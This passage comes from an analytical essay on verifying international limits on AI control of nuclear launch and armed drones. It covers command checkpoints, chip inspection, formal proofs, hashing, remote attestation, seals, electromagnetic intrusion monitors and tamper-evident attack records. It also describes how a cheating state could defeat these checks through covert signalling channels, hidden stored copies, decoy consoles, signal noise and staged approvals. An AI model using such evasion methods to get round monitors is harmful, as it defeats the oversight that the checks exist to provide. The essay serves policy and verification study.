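But the officers will obey any printed order with the right code. If the warning computer had the codes and could write to the printer, it could get the two officers to launch the missiles without interacting with the console itself. Inspectors could deal with this by extending the verification zone back to the place where the leader enters the code.

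Inspectors can trace where an order came from, but to judge whether the person who gave it decided independently of the computer, they would need evidence about how people use machine advice. Suppose a screen put the probability of attack at 97 per cent, and a leader with four minutes and no other information gave the order. A person made the decision and every connection complied with the rule, yet the computer's estimate effectively settled the matter. A leader who would have overruled the same estimate would have identical equipment, so inspecting the equipment could not distinguish the two cases.

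### Looking for AI chips

A state that refuses to show its code might still let inspectors look at its circuit boards, because a visual check exposes fewer secrets than reading code does. Mittelsteadt suggests checking whether a subsystem contains an AI chip. If it does not, and has no connection to AI elsewhere, AI probably does not control it.

AI models run mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers. A specialised chip does many of these multiplications at once, using less precise numbers and keeping memory close by. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but more slowly. In 2021 Mittelsteadt cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that within five years 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems would be of a kind used only for AI applications. He concluded that by then inspectors could recognise most machines with built-in AI by their chips.

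Those five years have passed, and he was right about the advantage of special hardware. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) explains that microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside motors, sensors and appliances, can in practice run only the simplest classifiers without an accelerator. Texas Instruments, which makes such chips, reports in *TI expands Microcontroller Portfolio and Software Ecosystem* (2026) that a model can run up to 90 times faster with its accelerator, on less than a hundredth of the energy.

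But the special hardware is no longer a separate, recognisable object. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power μNPUs* (2025) measured a range of commercially available microcontrollers with built-in neural accelerators. In March 2026 Texas Instruments added an accelerator to two microcontroller families, one for general use and one for real-time control. Dallas Innovates' *TI Debuts New Microcontrollers With 'TinyEngine' Neural Processing Units for Edge AI* quotes a company executive as saying that the accelerator was going into the "entire microcontroller portfolio". An inspector could soon find an AI-capable chip in a fuel pump even though the pump has never run a model.

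McKinsey estimated what share of the chips in AI systems is specialised, but an inspector who finds a specialised chip needs to know what share of machines with that chip use it for AI. That share falls as manufacturers put accelerators into more products. The absence of an accelerator is still useful evidence about a small device, but it is hard to confirm by eye because an accelerator is a patch of silicon inside a sealed package. The inspector must either trust the part number or take a chip apart.

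Mittelsteadt warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, and he recommended chip inspection only as a first pass before closer scrutiny. The problem is more basic in nuclear command, because a machine can launch a missile without AI. The cheapest processor available could run a test like Perimeter's, which checks for explosions and dead links to headquarters. An inspector looking for AI chips would pass such a machine, but one tracing commands would not, because a quarantine zone counts as a possible source of commands whatever program it runs.

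### Can the boundary be built and trusted?

Real equipment seldom divides neatly into zones. A drone's navigation and weapon programs may share a processor, memory and a power supply, and Mittelsteadt accepts that engineers may be unable to separate some subsystems. He proposes building the zones into new equipment as militaries replace the old. He compares this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still destroying its stockpile more than twenty years after joining in 1997. The comparison makes his proposal look better than it is, because destroying a stockpile removes a weapon, while adding a checkpoint changes a system that must work on demand, so the owner would have to retest the whole system.

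The drone experiment by Amorim and colleagues is better evidence that retrofitting is possible, since they kept the existing autopilots and built compartments around them. The work required two virtual machines and a new route for messages, and seL4 on its own lacks even a file system. A nuclear command system would be far larger, and no one has published an estimate of what separating its parts would cost.

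Opening a verification zone also gives a rival a chance to look for weaknesses in it. Mittelsteadt recognised in 2021 that an agreement might require accepting some loss of cybersecurity. The risk has grown since then, because AI models have become better at finding flaws in code. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave several of its models the source code of four programs with 21 known logic errors, and no hint of what the errors were. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found one error, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5.2 may have remembered some of them from published bug reports, but it found five of the nine errors that no model had recognised when asked about them without the code.

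An inspector who left with a copy of the checkpoint's code could use a model of this kind to search it for errors. But the owner can run the same search first, and a short program has fewer places for errors than a whole weapon system. The parties could also let inspectors read the code without taking a copy, under agreed restrictions that arms controllers call managed access. These measures reduce the risk, but the rival might still find an error that the owner missed. Lamberth and Scharre cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that describes this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general.

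A dishonest owner could try to send commands through a covert channel. For example, a computer in a quarantine zone might vary the current on a shared power line, or delay its messages by tiny amounts, and a hidden circuit in the verification zone could decode the pattern as an order to fire.

The coordinates that a mixed checkpoint admits could also hide a signal. A latitude with seven decimal places fixes a position to about a centimetre. Changing its last two digits moves the target by about a metre at most, which makes hardly any difference for a large bomb, but those digits can take 100 different values. Combined with the last two digits of the longitude, they allow 10,000 possible secret signals in every set of coordinates. The checkpoint could remove any such signal by rounding both numbers to five decimal places.

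Any hidden channel needs something at the receiving end to act on the signal. That end is in the verification zone, which inspectors may examine. Such inspection helps against hidden software, but much less against a circuit buried in a chip. Inspectors can also block only the channels they have thought of.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the machine in front of the inspectors. If the owner chooses it, the rest of the fleet may be different. Inspectors can avoid this by choosing machines at random, and the arithmetic then depends on how many the owner has altered. In a fleet of 200 drones of which 20 break the rule, the chance that a random sample of 27 contains none of the 20 is

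$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{179}{199}\times\cdots\times\frac{154}{174}\approx 0.05.$$

The sample therefore includes at least one violator about 95 per cent of the time. If only one drone breaks the rule, the same sample includes it 13.5 per cent of the time.

Sampling is reasonable for drones but poorly suited to nuclear command, where one altered console could be enough to breach a limit. A state has fewer launch-control centres than drones, so inspectors might visit them all, but they could still miss undeclared ones, the weakness that Baker found in nuclear inspections. An inspection also can't reveal what the owner installs later, so Mittelsteadt adds ways to detect subsequent changes through hashes (short codes computed from the software) and electromagnetic emissions.

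### Proving that a checkpoint works

A checkpoint is a small program with a narrow job, so it is a good candidate for a mathematical proof. Unlike a test, which tries some inputs, a proof can cover every input, or every input up to a stated size. A second program, called a proof checker, can confirm each step. The difficulty has been the labour. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and that its proof took years of expert work.

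AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume that each program does one thing at a time, and they rely on a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other errors in the libraries.

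Rivals could use such proofs without trusting each other's engineers. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that the checker is small and rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. The inspected state could have its own AI write one, and the inspectors could run it through a checker they brought. Programmers have written the checker for Lean, a popular proof language, in several programming languages, so an error in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Anthropic's proofs apply to the compiled code that a machine runs, so inspectors would not have to trust the compiler that translated the readable program.

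For the armed drone, the useful theorem would be that the release circuit receives a fire command only after a validly signed approval for the same coordinates, whatever messages arrive and in whatever order. Proving that the checkpoint never crashes would not be enough, because it could run for years without crashing and still let every fire command through.

The public record contains no such proof for a weapon, but researchers have flown related software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. The team proved the monitors' code correct but relied on tests to show that the monitors would not use too much time or memory. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, the Pentagon's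 research agency once invited expert hackers to attack a helicopter's flight-control computer running software built with similar methods, and the hackers failed to take control.

A proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI tool that had to translate into a formal statement the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool wrote x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false conclusion follows from it. A state that wanted to cheat could similarly prove that the checkpoint blocks unsigned fire commands in "operational mode" and leave a maintenance mode out of the theorem. Inspectors would have to read the theorem as suspiciously as lawyers read a contract, although it would be much shorter than the code.

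The software that a proved program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program with a proof of correctness and found a memory error in the supporting software. A proof about the checkpoint's code also cannot rule out a wire that bypasses the checkpoint.

Inspectors would also need to know that the machine runs the program that the proof covers. Many computers use a root of trust for this, a component that checks other software before letting it start. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's bug search found a flaw in one such component, Caliptra, that could let it run unverified firmware. A checkpoint with that flaw could run a different program even if the proof were valid.

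## Detecting changes after an inspection

An inspector could confirm that a launch console runs the approved program, and a technician could replace that program from a memory stick an hour later. Mittelsteadt and others have suggested ways to detect such a change. Industry already uses some of them against hackers, and nuclear inspectors put seals on containers. There is no public record of any of these methods being used to check a limit on AI in a weapon or a command post.

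### Breakout time and the interval between checks

To meet Nitze's standard, inspectors must find a violation, and their government must respond, within the breakout time, meaning the time the violation takes to become useful. If visits follow a known schedule, a cheat will start just after one of them, so the condition is roughly

$$T_{\text{interval}}+T_{\text{analysis}}+T_{\text{response}}<T_{\text{breakout}}.$$

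If silos take three years to build, yearly inspections leave about two years to study the evidence and react, but a program that takes an hour to install would require checks more than once an hour.

Surprise visits are more likely to detect long violations than short ones. Suppose inspectors arrive at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that at least one visit falls within a violation lasting $w$ days is $1-e^{-w/30}$. This is practically certain for a forbidden program that stays installed all year, but only 3.3 per cent for one installed for a day. Inspectors would probably catch a state that wanted a machine to control its missiles permanently, but not one that kept the program in storage and installed it only in a crisis. The state might also restore the approved program while the inspectors were still at the gate.

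### Hashing the approved code

Inspectors need a record of the approved program to detect changes, but the owner will not want them to take a copy. Mittelsteadt proposes that they take a hash instead, which is a fixed-length code computed from data of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or, in Mittelsteadt's example, the Book of Genesis. At the next visit, the inspectors hash the installed program and compare the result with their record.

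The comparison works because the same data always give the same hash, while changing a single character changes about half of the hash's bits. The hash is quick to calculate, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the program. It should also be infeasible to find two programs with the same hash.

It is especially important in arms control that two programs with the same hash be hard to find, because the party suspected of cheating writes the code. A dishonest owner could prepare a compliant program and a forbidden one, then vary harmless parts of both until their hashes matched. With SHA-256, this would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, compared with $2^{256}$ to match somebody else's program. Even so, a computer that tried a billion trillion programs per second would need more than ten billion years. Some older hash functions are weaker. In 2017 researchers published two different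 documents with the same hash under SHA-1, which the American standards agency had once approved. An agreement would therefore need a procedure for replacing its hash function.

A hash protects a secret only if the secret is hard to guess. If a settings file contained one of 10,000 possible targets and nothing else, an inspector could hash all 10,000 and see which hash matched. The owner can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeping the number secret.

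In practice, hashing is more likely to fail because somebody hashes the wrong thing. A hash of a missile's control program could not have verified the 1994 detargeting pledge, because the targets were data stored outside the program. Inspectors would have had to hash that data too. They would also need to control the calculation, because if the console computes its own hash, the owner can keep a copy of the approved program in spare memory and have the console hash that copy while it runs something else.

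Mittelsteadt also considers obfuscation, which turns a readable program into a scrambled one that does the same job. Inspectors could keep the scrambled version and compare it with the installed program character by character at each visit. In 2021 he cited an estimate from the Pentagon's research agency that an expert could undo the best available scrambling in about a day. Even without undoing it, a rival could run the program to learn what it does and look for weaknesses. The owner could also use the scrambling to hide a forbidden function, unless inspectors had read the original and watched the conversion. Obfuscation would avoid the risk of two programs having the same hash, but a good hash function already makes that very unlikely, so hashing is the better choice.

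### Attestation

Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a device to the weapon that would periodically hash the weapon's software and broadcast the result. But the approved hash never changes, so a distant observer couldn't tell the device from a transmitter that just repeated that hash.

In remote attestation, a trusted computer checks an untrusted one by sending it a challenge. The untrusted computer usually has to calculate a checksum of its own program as part of the response (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, *EMMA*, 2019). If the calculation includes a fresh random number from the challenge, a recording of an earlier response won't work. However, a device whose program has been changed could still produce the right response from a hidden copy of the approved program. The trusted side therefore also has to check how the device made the calculation, which EMMA does using the device's electromagnetic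 emissions.

In commercial systems, a protected part of the hardware usually hashes the software as the computer starts, combines the hash with the challenge, and signs both with a secret key that the computer's owner should be unable to extract. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an internet standard that separates three roles: the attester produces this evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. For a launch console, the attester would be a chip inside it, the verifier might be a joint technical team with a list of approved hashes, and the relying party would be the rival government.

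A related feature called secure boot prevents a computer from starting with unapproved system software. The manufacturer normally decides what to approve, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty's inspectors might take over that authority. The paper reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used related hardware in a pilot project with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests on AI models without exposing confidential material. Because the participants were cooperating, the pilot provides little evidence of how well the hardware would resist a state that wanted to cheat.

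Chip-based security has a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can sometimes repair the software that controls a chip, but usually not the circuits. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concludes that attestation that can resist a state with physical access to the chip still needs research and development.

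Most of this work is about data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers the accelerators that train large models but not ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues consider activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. They propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think only the chip features and the data interception might extend to small-scale use. The layers that depend on people work best when a violation needs many accomplices, but replacing the software in one console might need only one technician.

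A launch console would be an easier case than a data centre in one respect. Baker and colleagues attribute the poor security of AI chips partly to competition for speed, which leads designers to accept complexity and rush products to market. A console that checks a code and releases a signal does not need a fast chip, so its designers could use a slow, simple one and spend their effort on making it secure.

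### Who builds the chip, and what it is attached to

Neither side would readily trust a security chip that the other had made. The inspectors would fear a hidden circuit that approves forbidden software, while the owner would fear one that disables the missiles or transmits their secrets.

Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the design, supervising manufacture, and taking apart a random sample of the finished chips layer by layer to compare the circuits with the design. For a few hundred launch consoles, the two states could order several times as many chips as they needed, and each could choose some to destroy and examine. A small sample would probably miss a single altered chip. The process would also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms for AI accelerators, and another four years to deploy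 them widely. A small order of simple chips might go faster, but nobody has published a plan for one.

Even a perfect chip can certify only the computer it is part of. A cheating state could keep an approved console in storage to answer every challenge with a genuine signature, while a different console controlled the missiles. Giving each chip a unique identity doesn't help, because the stored console has the right identity.

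Ansari describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the request must come from less than 150 metres away. This would expose a substitute in another city but would not distinguish two consoles in the same room, especially since ordinary delays inside a computer can exceed a microsecond. To rule out a substitute in the same room, inspectors have to follow the cables from the chip to the missiles and make sure nobody moves them afterwards.

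### Seals and enclosures

Seals help inspectors tell whether equipment has been opened between visits. Inspectors close a box or a cable joint with a device whose random pattern, such as scratches in metal or the arrangement of cut optical fibres, is very hard to reproduce. They photograph the pattern and compare it at the next visit. If it matches and the box has no other opening, they conclude that nobody has reached inside. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, routinely uses seals on containers and equipment.

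On a launch console, inspectors could seal the case, the joints of the missile cables, and the socket used to load software. A technician trying to load new software from a memory stick would then have to break a seal or find another way in. A cheat might reopen a seal without visible damage, replace it with a convincing copy, or cut through the back of the case. Seals also cannot stop a forbidden instruction sent through a cable that the agreement allows.

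Ansari argues that verification should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than to make equipment tamper-proof, because no hardware will keep out a state that has unlimited access to it. Baker and colleagues similarly propose tamper-evident enclosures, which show if someone has got in, with inspectors regularly examining a random sample.

A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. Seals therefore deter a government that plans to cheat secretly for years, because the next inspection could expose it. They do much less to deter a government that expects to be at war within days, which is when it would be most tempted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

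Cameras and electronic seals that report immediately would shorten the delay in detecting changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for data centres, combines cameras, chip features and inspectors, and notes that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. Such equipment is harder to use at a nuclear command post, because the owner might switch off every transmitter in a crisis to avoid revealing the post's location or activity. The other side would then have to decide whether the silence meant concealment or ordinary caution.

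### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a sensor to an inspected weapon to detect later changes to its software. The current a processor draws depends partly on the instructions it is carrying out, and this current produces weak radio signals as a side effect. The sensor would recognise the signals produced by the approved software and raise an alarm if they changed, without needing to read any code.

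He bases this on Pentagon-funded research that he says detected injected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. He concludes that a similar system could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". The figure comes from *IDEA*, by Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), which does not support so strong a conclusion.

In the training phase, the IDEA system records emissions from a device known to be clean while it runs its program with many different inputs. It cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and groups similar ones to form a dictionary. On one test board each piece lasted five millionths of a second, or about 250 ticks of the clock. During monitoring, the system replaces each piece of the new signal $x$ with the closest entry in the dictionary, which gives a reconstructed signal $y$. It then averages the squared difference over the last $L$ samples:

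$$\tilde e(n)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\bigl(x(n-i)-y(n-i)\bigr)^2.$$

Familiar code produces a small difference. When the average difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the system reports an intrusion. A lower threshold catches more intrusions but produces more false alarms.

The largest experiment used three short programs on a small development board, with an antenna one to three metres away. The team recorded 2,009 runs, 424 of them infected. The system was very good at detecting code that encrypted data or flooded a network with traffic. It had more trouble with small changes to the program itself, which most closely match what an arms inspector would look for. Only 22 runs had such changes, and to catch them all, the team had to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 1 per cent for two of the programs and up to 12 per cent for the third.

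Khan and colleagues then attacked a syringe pump, a temperature controller and a robotic arm, all built around the Arduino UNO, a cheap hobbyist circuit board. A probe picked up the signals, and the system detected every attack with no false alarms, even when the attack added only two lines of code. But each device had just 25 clean test runs, and a total of 75 runs without a false alarm is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

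A military drone would be much harder to monitor this way. The Arduino's processor runs at 16 megahertz with no operating system, while a drone may have several processor cores doing different jobs at once. Khan and colleagues left multi-core processors to future research. On a board running Linux, the foreign code had to be about four times as long for the system to detect it as reliably. Large programs are also difficult to record completely, because a program with 20 nested yes-or-no decisions can have more than a million possible paths. A launch console with a simple, fixed program might suit the method better than a drone would.

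*Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) tested a similar idea on a Siemens controller used in factories worldwide. The method could detect small changes to the controller's program, but the existing hardware would need modifications, which the paper describes. The controller is closer to launch equipment than a hobbyist board is, though its owner was again on the defenders' side.

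An owner who wanted to cheat could add noise to the signal. In the IDEA tests, the system's score for separating infected runs from clean ones fell from over 99 per cent with a clear signal to 67 per cent with a noisy one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. An owner could also leave the monitored processor alone and run the forbidden program on another computer. The sensor would detect nothing unusual, so inspectors would still have to trace where commands come from.

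Militaries shield sensitive computers because spies can exploit their emissions, and Khan and colleagues note that attackers have used them to steal cryptographic keys. A useful sensor would have to sit inside the shield, within range of equipment that handles launch codes. The owner would probably insist on an information barrier, a device that shows the inspectors only an agreed result such as "changed" or "unchanged".

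### Four false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low until the checks add up. Suppose an agreement covers 400 devices, all of them compliant, and a sensor checks each one once a day:

$$400\times 0.01=4 \text{ false alarms a day},\qquad 4\times 365=1{,}460 \text{ a year}.$$

If the sensor also caught one real violation during the year, that alarm would be one of 1,461. At the 12 per cent rate from the hardest IDEA test, the sensor would produce 48 false alarms a day.

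Continuous monitoring would make the problem worse, because the IDEA rates apply to each run of a program. If each of the 400 devices ran its program once a minute and the sensor judged every run, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 5,760 false alarms a day. Even with a single daily check of each device, the rate would have to be about 0.0007 per cent to produce only one false alarm a year. Demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 400,000 clean runs without an alarm, while Khan and colleagues had 1,585 in their largest experiment.

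If the errors were random, testing a device again after each alarm, with the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would leave about 15 false alarms a year. But Mittelsteadt expects some errors to come from ageing circuits, power lines or radar jamming, which could also cause false alarms in the second test.

He argues that an uncertain sensor is still useful because its alarm only has to prompt a closer look. That is reasonable when a closer look takes little effort. Sending inspectors to a nuclear site four times a day would exhaust both governments' patience, and the inspectors might come to dismiss a real alarm. Comparing hashes would be an easier response, since it produces practically no false alarms on unchanged software, but it would miss some attacks. The attack on the syringe pump took over the program while it was running and did not need to alter the stored copy, so a hash of that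 copy could still have matched.

### Updates and models that keep learning

Most changes to military software are legitimate. Programmers fix errors, close security holes and adapt the software to new equipment, and even a one-character correction changes its hash completely. If the owners of 400 devices updated each one monthly, inspectors would see 4,800 mismatches a year even if no one had violated the limits.

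The parties could agree that the owner must submit each new version of the program in advance. The inspectors would examine the changes and add its hash to the approved list. Secure boot could require both sides' signatures before starting the program. The inspectors would also have to remove old versions from the list, or the owner could reinstall one with a known weakness and exploit it.

This arrangement would let a rival delay repairs to a state's nuclear launch equipment. The rival would also learn that the current version had a flaw, possibly before the owner had fixed it. Few governments would accept that. An emergency rule might let the owner install a repair at once and declare it within, say, three days, but a state that cheated could then run anything it liked for those three days.

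Keeping the approved code small would help. Mittelsteadt notes that inspectors could hash only the verification zones. The owner could then update the rest of the code freely, provided none of it could send a forbidden command past the checkpoint. A short checkpoint program should rarely need changing, and when it did, the owner could supply a new mathematical proof with the updated version.

The cryptography may also need updating. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Ansari warns that replacing a cryptographic method built into a chip's circuits requires replacing the chip. For a sealed launch console, that would mean breaking the seals and inspecting it again.

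An AI model that keeps learning changes its stored numbers, called weights, so its hash goes out of date each time. The parties could require the owner to freeze the weights between approved versions, which would suit a program that classifies radar tracks but would defeat the purpose of a system meant to adapt during a battle. Without a freeze, they would have to treat the model as unverified and make sure it could not issue the restricted command.

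Mittelsteadt worries that a model's changes to itself would alter its emissions and set off the sensor. But a sensor that works like IDEA might also miss a change that made a cautious warning program reckless. The signal that IDEA analyses depends mainly on the sequence of instructions, and a retrained model can perform the same sequence of multiplications with different numbers. A hash of the weights would reveal the change, but not whether the new model was more dangerous.

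## Using secure records to show that a person gave the command

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose checking what a weapon did, since inspecting its software shows what it could do on the day of the visit. The owner would record each attack in a way that made later changes detectable, and a treaty organisation could ask to see the record. The paper comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updates the scheme but writes that engineers still have to develop and test it. Both works are about drones and other remotely controlled weapons, not nuclear command.

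### Why they would check afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann note that switching a software setting or loading a new program may be enough to make a remotely controlled drone fully autonomous. Inspectors would have to read the drone's software to prove that it has no such option, which armed forces would find far too intrusive. Altmann adds that even if armed forces allowed the inspection, they could upload a different version soon afterwards. He and Gubrud conclude that it is virtually impossible to prove in advance that a drone lacks this option.

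Mittelsteadt's checkpoints would give inspectors less code to read, but he means them mainly for new equipment. Gubrud and Altmann are probably right about the drones that armies already own.

Altmann would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, since inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts, but he considers it too late because around 40 countries already have armed drones. In 2024 he still thought states could ban autonomous weapons before coming to depend on them. That now looks optimistic, because GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes such weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The recording scheme could still work, but some states would have to give up weapons they are using.

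### From the console to the weapon

The operator's console saves the video and other data on the screen, the commands it receives, and footage of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting these codes in physical keys that the weapon can't work without, so that both people have to account for their keys. The essential part of the record starts just before the operator selects a target and ends with the attack command or, in Altmann's version, shortly after it.

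The state that owns the weapon keeps the record, because releasing it immediately would help the enemy. But the state could also edit the record. A device called a glass box therefore stores the time of the attack command and a hash of the record, which would reveal any later change. Gubrud and Altmann call the time and hash together a use-of-force identifier. The design of the glass box's hardware and software is publicly known, unlike that of a "black box".

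Inspectors from the treaty organisation periodically download the identifiers and check that the glass boxes are working and properly installed. States could also collect the identifiers on a national server and let the organisation download them over a secure link. A thief who stole the whole database could learn from the times how often a force had fired and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get only gibberish, but this is true only of the hashes.

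The weapon has its own glass box, which detects when a missile leaves or a gun fires. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier over the normal control link, and the weapon's glass box stores that too.

Suppose the console logs a command to fire at 14:03:20 and the drone's glass box detects a missile launch at 14:03:22. The operator could have caused that launch. If the missile had left at 14:03:18, the command would have come too late to cause it. The identifier stored on the drone also shows that the drone was in contact with that console at about the time of the attack.

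Inspectors would also have to compare the video from the console with the drone's own data, because the order of the times does not prove that the drone attacked the target the operator had chosen. The recorded order is reliable only if the two clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or more a day, so after a few days without correction, the records could show two events two seconds apart in the wrong order. Satellite time signals would correct the drift, but an enemy could jam them and the owner could fake them.

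Months later, when the record can no longer affect the fighting, the treaty organisation asks for it. Altmann expects a delay of not much more than a year. The organisation hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the hash stored in the glass box. If they match, the owner has not changed the record since the glass box stored the hash, and inspectors can examine it to see whether a person chose the target and gave the command.

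Gubrud and Altmann want the state to be able to reveal only selected details, but a single hash of the whole record can't be used to check only part of it. The glass box could instead hash the video, the commands and the identity codes separately, each with a secret random number added, and then hash the list of results. The state could later hand over the commands, their random number and the list, and keep the video secret. The organisation would hash the commands with their random number, check that the result is on the list, and then check that the hash of the list matches the stored identifier.

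Some weapons destroy themselves and their glass boxes when they attack. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This loses much of the benefit of two boxes, because both hashes then come from one station under one owner. Jamming could also cut off the last seconds of data, which matter most. Altmann says the rules for these weapons still need work. This is a large gap, since many attack drones, including those Ukraine used against Russian bombers in 2025, explode on their targets.

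### How many records to check

The organisation could not examine every attack in a long war, so Altmann suggests choosing some at random. Let $N$ be the number of recorded engagements, $m$ the number of these that were unlawful because no person gave the command, and $n$ the number of records the organisation checks. $C(a,b)$ means the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. There are $C(N,n)$ possible samples, of which $C(N-m,n)$ contain only lawful engagements. If every sample is equally likely, the chance that the organisation picks at least one unlawful engagement is

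$$P=1-\frac{C(N-m,n)}{C(N,n)}.$$

For 1,000 engagements, 10 of them unlawful, 100 checks give

$$P=1-\frac{C(990,100)}{C(1000,100)}\approx 0.65,$$

while 300 checks give about 0.97. The organisation would need 258 checks for a 95 per cent chance, which means asking a government for the records of more than a quarter of its attacks.

A smaller sample can still catch a persistent violator. If a state had 1,000 engagements a year, 10 of them unlawful, and the organisation checked 100 each year, the state would have only about a 4 per cent chance of escaping detection for three years. A single unlawful attack is much harder to find, since the 100 checks would include it only 10 per cent of the time.

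The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every unlawful engagement they examine. If they recognised only half, 100 checks would expose at least one of the 10 about 40 per cent of the time, and 300 checks about 80 per cent.

Inspectors can do better than chance if they have reason to suspect a particular attack. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control. He also suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet.

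### Missing, staged and thoughtless approvals

A state could keep armed drones without glass boxes, and their attacks would not appear in any sample of records. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. An enemy who recovered the wreck of a drone with no glass box would then have some evidence of a violation, though the owner could accuse the enemy of removing the box. For registered drones, the glass box in the drone could be compared with the one in its console. If the drone's box had logged 40 shots and the console's only 38 commands, the state would have to explain the two extra shots.

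Real records can also disappear in war, when shells hit control stations and drones crash. If a state lost 50 of its 1,000 records, all 10 unlawful attacks could be among them. The organisation would know from the identifiers that the records had existed, but it couldn't recover a video from its hash. An agreement could limit unexplained losses, though an honest state under heavy attack might exceed the limit. Jamming can also leave a lawful attack without an identifier on the weapon, if the link fails just after the command.

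A matching hash also does not show that the recorded scene was real. The state could not film a false approval after the attack, because the glass box would already have stored the hash. But it could feed prepared footage to the console beforehand, and the glass box would hash that too. Sealing the camera and its cable would make this harder, but would not help if a real operator sat at the console and pressed the button whenever a program signaled them to.

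Gubrud and Altmann try to rule out this kind of approval by setting standards for the decision. The operator might have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it. They criticise a 2012 Pentagon directive for not making clear whether an operator has to mark a target on the screen or only has to say "Go". Their standards also require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data".

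Taken literally, the last of these conditions would rule out almost any modern camera, since cameras process raw data before they show a picture. Inspectors could more realistically look at how long an operator had to decide. Forty approvals in 20 minutes would average 30 seconds each. That pace would justify questions but not prove a violation, because the operator might have studied the targets beforehand. A slower approval could still be thoughtless, since people tend to trust machine advice too readily (automation bias).

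### The START missile tapes

The United States and Russia have exchanged sensitive records of their nuclear missiles before. These included telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, telemetry gives information about a missile's launch weight, how long its engines burn, its throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can carry) and how often it manoeuvres to release warheads. The 1991 START treaty limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles and counted a set number of warheads for each missile type, so telemetry helped each side check the other's compliance.

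An earlier treaty, SALT II, had banned withholding telemetry when this would impede verification. But it did not specify which data verification required, so the country testing the missile could decide what to encrypt. START was much stricter. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each side had to broadcast all its telemetry and could not encrypt it, jam it, or store it in a capsule for later recovery instead. After each test, the launching side also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast.

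Each side could make exceptions for up to 11 test flights a year. But as the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains, neither side could ever encrypt data about the missile's stages or the mechanism that released the warheads. The exceptions therefore protected some secrets about the warheads without hiding the data most relevant to the limits.

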